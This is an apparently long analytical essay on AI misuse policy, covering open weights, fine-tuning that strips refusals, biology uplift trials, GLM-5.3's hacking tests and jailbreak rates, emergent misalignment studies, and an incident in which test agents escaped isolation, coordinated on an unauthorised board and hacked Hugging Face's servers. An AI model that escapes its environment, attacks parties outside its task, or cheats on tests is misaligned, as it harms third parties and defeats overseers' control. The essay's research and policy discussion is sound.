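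Some of the money so far has come voluntarily from AI companies. Their efforts include Project Glasswing, OpenAI's grant programme for cybersecurity, and Patch the Planet, which OpenAI announced in June and runs with the security company Trail of Bits to improve open-source software. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing and the grant programme important but insufficient. Rescorla would give priority to critical systems, such as hospitals and water supplies, and to widely used open-source programs that have no large company behind them. Many of these operate on very small budgets, and he thinks government funding could be extremely effective there. The maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down already had plenty of reports and needed people with time to write the patches.

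## Where catastrophic-risk researchers disagree

Researchers who worry about catastrophe object to the idea that a society with good defences elsewhere, such as software patching and DNA-order screening, can stop relying on safeguards in models or on limits on who may have the strongest models. Some of them think a single successful attack could be catastrophic. Others worry about AI systems that cause harm even when no user wants them to. Hardly anyone in this debate objects to funding the other defences.

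### One finding, two policies

Both sides accept that fine-tuning can easily remove a model's refusals. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish report that their fine-tuned model refused only 5 of 783 harmful requests, while the original refused 744. They thought misuse of the models then available could do only limited damage, but they expected later models to be far more dangerous in hacking and biology. They also note that fine-tuning costs orders of magnitude less than building a model, so releasing a model's weights lets many more people make a harmful version. Because a release can't be reversed, they "strongly recommend" that developers evaluate the risks of fine-tuning before deciding whether to release the weights.

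Narayanan and colleagues took the same fact as a reason to defend the attackers' targets, but they were thinking mostly of how existing models could help scammers and propagandists. Lermen and colleagues were thinking of a model that did not exist yet. Which conclusion someone prefers will depend on how much danger they expect the next model to add, with those who expect little siding with Narayanan and those who expect a great deal siding with Lermen, and refusal rates can't be used to settle the disagreement.

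*Safeguarding the Safeguards*, by Oliver Guest, Michael Aird and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, combined the two policies. It proposed limiting open release of the most powerful models and recommended "hardening" society against misuse, for instance by patching software. It also warned that work on alignment can create a false sense of security, so that people skip precautions they would otherwise take. Narayanan and Kapoor have the same worry about nonproliferation.

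That paper also describes a "dangerous valley" problem, which applies well to refusals in open models. Better alignment can make a system safe enough for its developer to want to release it while it is still too dangerous for everyone else. A model that refuses nearly everything in a pre-release test may reassure the developer's lawyers and customers, even though some copies will lose those refusals within days of release.

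### When one failure is too many

Suppose a defence stops 99% of attempts. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Scams | Attempts to start a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 100 |
| Expected successes | 100 | 1 |
| Harm from each success | $1,000 | $1 trillion |
| Expected harm | $100,000 | $1 trillion |
| Chance that at least one succeeds | practically 100% | 63% |

Most societies already put up with more fraud than this. Nobody would accept the other column, even though the defence is equally good in both. If *d* is the share of attempts that the defence stops, and *n* attempts are independent of one another, the chance that at least one gets through is

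P = 1 − *d*ⁿ

If a defence has a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. To bring that below 1%, the defence would have to stop about 99.99% of attempts.

An imperfect safeguard applied before DNA screening can therefore be worth having when the harm is extreme. If a provider's safeguards stop 90% of the attempts and DNA screening stops 99% of the rest, P falls from 63% to about 10%. The same provider safeguards would reduce successful scams from 100 to 10 and save $90,000, which might not cover the cost of refusing honest people. When Narayanan and colleagues call alignment pointless against anyone with a small budget, they treat a safeguard that a determined person can beat as one that achieves nothing, but even a safeguard that most attackers beat could matter when the harm is a pandemic.

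The calculation overstates the benefit of the upstream safeguard, because people who get past a provider are probably also good at getting past a screening company. Suppose the ten who remain are skilled enough that screening stops only 95% of them. P is then about 40%, which is still lower than 63%, but the improvement is much smaller than the one calculated above. And if the attackers run an open-weight model with its refusals removed, they bypass the provider altogether.

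The other weak point is the number of attempts. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has long written about AI risk, observes in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) that the median attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism by non-state groups killed no one. He adds that the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't scale. Most attackers have failed because they were incompetent, not because an AI safeguard stopped them. This is good evidence about ordinary bioterrorism but weaker evidence about the worst case, since a list with a median of zero deaths can still contain one attack that kills millions. An AI model might also help attackers overcome the incompetence that has protected people so far.

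### The evidence on biology

Hong and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether models help people overcome that incompetence. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), they randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with help from AI models or with the internet only. The combined tasks resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the novices with AI and 6.6% of those with the internet only.

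The models of mid-2025 made no visible difference to the most important result, the share of participants who finished, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that laboratory work is one of the hard parts. But only four of 77 people finished with AI and five of 76 without. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to about 6 points better, so the trial can't rule out that AI nearly doubled the success rate. Across the individual tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. It is fair to conclude that AI had no large effect on beginners, but not that it had no effect at all.

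The models have also improved since. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and no published trial has tested novices using a 2026 model in a laboratory.

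The two results can be reconciled because they concern different attackers. A beginner often fails at the hands-on work, by contaminating the sample or being unable to tell why the cells died. A well-funded group can hire people with those skills, but may want help with planning or with a problem its staff haven't met before. A model that is useless to the beginner could therefore still be valuable to the group. Well-funded groups are rarer, but they are also the most likely to have the laboratory and materials that the March 2024 essay treats as the real barrier.

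Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that this barrier will last. In a post that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, he worries that sufficiently capable models may let people quickly weaponise pandemic-level viruses "with widely available materials". He says defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines. If he is right about the materials, controls on physical supplies, the downstream defence that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument needs most, would be much less effective. Vaccines, another downstream defence, would arrive only after many people had died.

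Amodei presents this as a worry, not a finding, and says that testing before release should settle it. The evidence doesn't show that such models exist, but it also gives little reason to think that a screening system with gaps could handle them if they did. For biology, there still seems to be a good case for keeping some protection near the model despite Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, at least until somebody shows that the physical defences work on their own.

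### What Anthropic wants

Amodei was explaining why Anthropic hadn't signed the technology industry's July letter supporting open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the letter to the arrival of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Officials in Washington were considering action against such models, and some of the letter's supporters suspected Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business.

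He replied that Anthropic had never asked for one. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and said that forbidding American companies to use Chinese models would not stop terrorists or hackers, since they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His main fear is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States, whether or not they publish the weights.

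On misuse, his position is closer to the removal argument, and he thinks open weights may carry a higher risk. He disagreed with the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

Amodei wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to stop companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones on an industrial scale. He also wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He thinks the testing would have to be global to work, and that China might agree to it because it has as much to fear from biological weapons as anyone.

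Even a single test for all models would be harder for open ones to pass, because after a bad result their developers have few remedies besides filtering the training data. Amodei mentions research on training models in separable modules, which might one day provide another remedy. Until it does, a strict test would stop some open models that would pass if their developers kept them closed. That may be right for a model that could help start an epidemic, but it is fair to read the proposal as a limit on open weights. Alexander calls Amodei's statement ambiguous for a similar reason. The industry expected open models to acquire dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and the statement supported only open models without such abilities.

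Anthropic also has a lot of money at stake. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that the company reached a valuation of $965 billion in May and was preparing to go public. According to Mint's *Anthropic versus Nvidia differ on how to contain Chinese AI*, David Sacks, who had recently left his post as White House AI adviser, told the industry to watch the company "like a hawk". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta warned that curbs on Chinese models risked regulatory capture, in which regulated companies end up steering the regulation. The Next Web reports that Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, wrote that the names missing from the letter were more interesting than the names on it.

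Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. The Next Web notes that he has argued for years that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. His consistency doesn't remove the conflict of interest, and several of his critics have one too. Zuckerberg's company works on open models, and Nvidia, whose chief executive promoted the letter, would lose sales under the chip controls that Amodei prefers. These conflicts are a reason to look for independent evidence, which soon became available on hacking.

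### GLM-5.3

On 29 September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported Anthropic's tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They said the model, like Mythos Preview, could build a complete software attack on its own, and that Z.ai had released it "without meaningful safeguards".

GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview had similar results on tests of hacking ability. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance. On a harder test run by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos in 6%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking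 abilities*. Two other leading open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero.

Anthropic's researchers also timed their own part in building attacks with the model. One gave a smaller version of the model public information about two known flaws, and it combined them into a working attack. The researcher spent 20 minutes on the task, and the model worked for eight hours at a cost of $20.40. In another session, the full model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious page. That took less than an hour of a researcher's attention over a day.

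Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but none of them worked on the safeguarded Claude models. The 64% comes from presenting the attack as authorised security testing. This illustrates the context argument, because the model was unaltered but couldn't check whether the authorisation was real. The 100% comes from a copy with its refusals removed. This illustrates the removal argument, because the model had refused a direct malicious request before it was altered. Claude's resistance has a drawback, since similar caution blocked Hugging Face's investigators.

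Anthropic has an obvious interest in the result it reports, but its word is not the only evidence for the central facts. The most useful check comes from the US government. In July CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In September it gave GLM-5.3 the same ranking among open-weight models and estimated that it was about four months behind the American frontier, according to Kumari, who adds that some of the American models in that comparison were open only to vetted users. Anthropic said its own results broadly matched CAISI's. FAR.AI searched for jailbreaks in July and found none that worked widely on Claude Fable 5, which supports part of what Anthropic said about its own models' safeguards.

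Critics disputed the implications of these findings. Tom's Hardware found the removal of refusals unsurprising, since altered open models are common. It added that a model of this size takes so much computing power that a petty criminal with a laptop would be unable to run it, though a gang could rent the machines. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, Nathan Lambert argued more broadly in an *Interconnects* audio essay that the alarm about a future open version was misguided and ran too many unknowns together. GLM-5.3 has since resolved one of those unknowns, whether such a model would come soon, but how much damage it will do is still uncertain.

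Z.ai denied being careless. Baptista and Chen report that the company said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Those systems don't protect downloaded copies. The company also argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools, and that a few closed companies shouldn't control them.

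Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the newsletter of DeepLearning.AI, an education company. If maintainers worked at the rate they patched Anthropic's first reports, they would fix about one flaw in eight in that time. According to the newsletter, the release lent credibility to both sides of the debate. That seems right for hacking, since a hospital's security staff can download GLM-5.3 as easily as a criminal can, and Anthropic's own report acknowledges the benefit to defenders. The model's results don't carry over to biology, because a hospital can't fix its patients' vulnerability to a pathogen the way it can fix a flaw in its software.

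### Harm that starts with the model

The March 2024 essay is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and colleagues discussed rogue AI, meaning systems that seek power or deceive people, briefly in a footnote to their December 2023 essay. They see no reason to think that a rogue system will ever be more capable than people who do harm with AI's help. They argue that society will have to prepare for well-resourced malicious users long before rogue systems. Since alignment won't protect people from those users, they write, whether it would protect them from rogue AI "is moot".

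The last step doesn't follow. Suppose that malicious users make 100 serious attacks a year, misbehaving AI systems make 900, and defences stop 90% of both, so 100 attacks succeed. If better alignment prevented all 900 AI attacks, only ten attacks would succeed, even though alignment had done nothing about the malicious users. The question would be moot only if the defences built against people were so good that it no longer mattered how often AI systems misbehaved. The footnote also assumes that both kinds of attacker start with the same access. A criminal usually starts outside a company's network, while an AI system working inside it may already have passwords and permission to change files.

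The body of the same essay is more cautious than the footnote. It predicts that alignment will matter more as people give AI systems more autonomy and use them in more consequential situations, and it leaves open whether present methods will lead to more secure ones.

Experiments on fine-tuning have since made this harder to dismiss. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. One such answer was that AI should enslave humans.

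This behavior differs from the loss of refusals that Qi's team measured. Models with their refusals trained away do what a harmful user asks, whereas this one often still refused harmful requests but volunteered malicious advice to people who had not asked for it. The victim would be an honest user, who has no hidden purpose for the model to miss and whose account would not look suspicious to an analyst reviewing customers.

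Follow-up work suggests that emergent misalignment is general but reversible. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, among other data. Up to 40% of their models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI traced the effect partly to internal patterns that the model had learned from text about villains. They restored good behaviour by fine-tuning the model on a few hundred harmless examples.

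These results partly count against the slogan that AI safety is not a model property, because the hostile behaviour is in the parameters and goes wherever the model goes. A tester could find it without knowing who the user is. But the results also support the removal argument, since good behaviour is as easy to disturb as refusals are. The purpose given in the training data still matters. When Betley's team kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a security class, training on it did not have the same effect.

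All of this evidence comes from models' written answers to questions, mostly after researchers had trained them on bad examples. It shows that a narrow cause can lead to broad misbehaviour, but not that a deployed system would also misbehave in its actions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 some did act, though for a different reason. OpenAI was testing how well its most advanced models could hack as agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks. According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, the models broke out of the test environment, gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face's servers.

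METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' records in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

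The set-up clearly failed. The agents had been told to hack something, the barriers around them leaked, and they could communicate when they shouldn't have been able to. But the break-in also depended on the model's behaviour. A sealed network would have prevented the break-in, and so would a model that kept to its assigned targets, even on a leaky network, so it doesn't help to ask which of the two was the real cause.

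The incident fits one reading of Narayanan and Kapoor's slogan quite well. Nobody could have worked out from the parameters alone that a real company would be attacked, because that depended on the network, the scoring and the number of agents working together. Some 500 agents in the same test didn't join in, so the set-up alone didn't determine the outcome either. The incident doesn't support the footnote, however. Alignment is meant to produce tendencies such as staying within one's instructions, which here would have protected a company that had no part in the test.

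These events are also hard to attribute to a lack of context. A chatbot asked to write a friendly email can't see the web page that the email links to, but an agent working through a company's servers has a great deal of evidence about whose servers they are.

Hugging Face's defences didn't keep the agents out between 11 and 13 July, but it disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, which gives some support for investing in downstream defence and reflects poorly on OpenAI's monitoring of its own tests.

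Narayanan and Kapoor answer fears about loss of control at greater length in *AI as Normal Technology*. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. In their view, an AI system becomes dangerous by having power, and organisations hand over power gradually, after a system has proved itself where mistakes do little harm. Both before and after that, people can limit what the system can do by giving it only the access a task needs, monitoring it, and building in ways to stop it, as engineers already do with other risky systems.

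They could fairly say that the Hugging Face incident was an ordinary security failure with ordinary remedies. OpenAI hadn't given the agents any authority over Hugging Face, and a properly isolated test would have contained them. The incident wasn't a catastrophe, and METR's account of the agents' aim doesn't suggest a plan to seize power. Even so, it weakens the reassuring part of their answer. The agents found a way into a real company's servers without anyone granting them access. OpenAI failed to contain them even though it is one of the best-resourced AI developers in the world and had every reason to expect the test's dangers. If safety is to depend mainly on controls outside the model, someone has to apply those controls more reliably than OpenAI did.

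The incident offers evidence both for and against open weights. The agents came from a closed developer, and Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate them. But *AI #179 Part 2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes notes according to which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had permanently deactivated the model responsible. A developer could not do that with a model whose weights are public. Open-weight models have also shown the same kind of misbehaviour. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 violate its instructions in some tests and complete multi-stage attacks in others.

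### Whether to act before the first disaster

Alexander reports that most AI safety organisations have stayed "quietly neutral" on open weights, although some supporters of open weights suspect that people who fear catastrophe are opposed as a group. He knows of no organisation that has made the issue central to its campaigning, but says he may not be up to date. A few have proposed policies that would end open weights, though they describe this as collateral damage.

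Alexander is also neutral, because he thinks governments dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly once one has happened. He would therefore put political effort into prevention only where waiting for the first disaster would be too late. He thinks this is true of a takeover by superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready, but not of misuse. He expects that either criminals will do billions of dollars of damage with open models and the government will then ban the models, or defenders will manage to cope. He also expects AI to make a bioterrorist twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times more effective. Two deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax letter would be enough to cause a panic, he argues, though he admits that this sounds callous.

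This reverses the priorities of Narayanan and colleagues, who thought misuse came first and made rogue AI moot. Alexander also takes the benefits of open weights seriously. Only open weights let people own their AI outright instead of using it on a company's terms, and he thinks that might matter a great deal to people's future freedom.

Alexander acknowledges that the strongest counterargument to his policy is that bioterrorism is rare and AI is improving fast, so there may be no small attack in the interval between a twofold and a thousandfold improvement. In an illustration with invented numbers, the effect doubles every four months, so going from twofold to about a thousandfold takes nine doublings, or three years. If serious attempts occur at random, once every five years on average, the chance of at least one in that time is 1 − e^(−3/5), or about 45%. At one attempt a year, it is about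 95%. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly, and he expects the damage from hacking to alarm people in any case. The 95% figure is the better guide if he is right, but otherwise his policy relies on an event with about a 45% chance of happening.

People would also have to act on a warning in time, and early evidence on whether they would is mixed. Alexander counts the Hugging Face incident among the events that show how people react. Within weeks, two members of Congress had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large providers to be able to shut a model down. But when Altman visited Congress in the same period, he told reporters the incident had "not really" come up. And a ban passed after a disaster would come too late to stop the model that caused it.

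On the danger of takeover, Alexander relies instead on the gap between open and closed models. He estimates that the best open models are about six months behind the closed ones, says the gap has held for several years, and expects it to last. If closed models are safe and open ones aren't, that leaves about six months to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap in hacking has shrunk to four to seven months, from six to ten through most of 2025.

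Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read weekly newsletter on AI, doesn't share Alexander's neutrality, and one of his headings reads "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". On this view, better refusal training or longer testing would change little, because the danger comes from giving up control of the strongest models. He limits the claim to frontier models, so it doesn't cover the smaller ones that most businesses use. His position is stronger than that of Amodei, who expects testing to show whether an open model is too risky and hopes that new training methods will help. It is also stronger than that of Cullen O'Keefe, who only denied that any one place for a safeguard is always best.

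Mowshowitz supports the kill switch bill, although it would cover only models that a company hosts, not open models. He points out that a published model can't have such a switch, and he calls the exemption special treatment for models that are unsafe in precisely this respect.

He disagrees most sharply with people who want a law that would both address catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, and let anyone publish any open model, regardless of what the government learns about it. He says a bill can do at most one of these things. That is right if an open model can itself cause the catastrophe, because a regulator with no power over its release could only prepare for the consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that preparing for the consequences is the right policy. That answer is at least arguable for hacking, because a company can patch a flaw after the first attacks, but the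 first victims of an epidemic can't protect themselves after they are infected.
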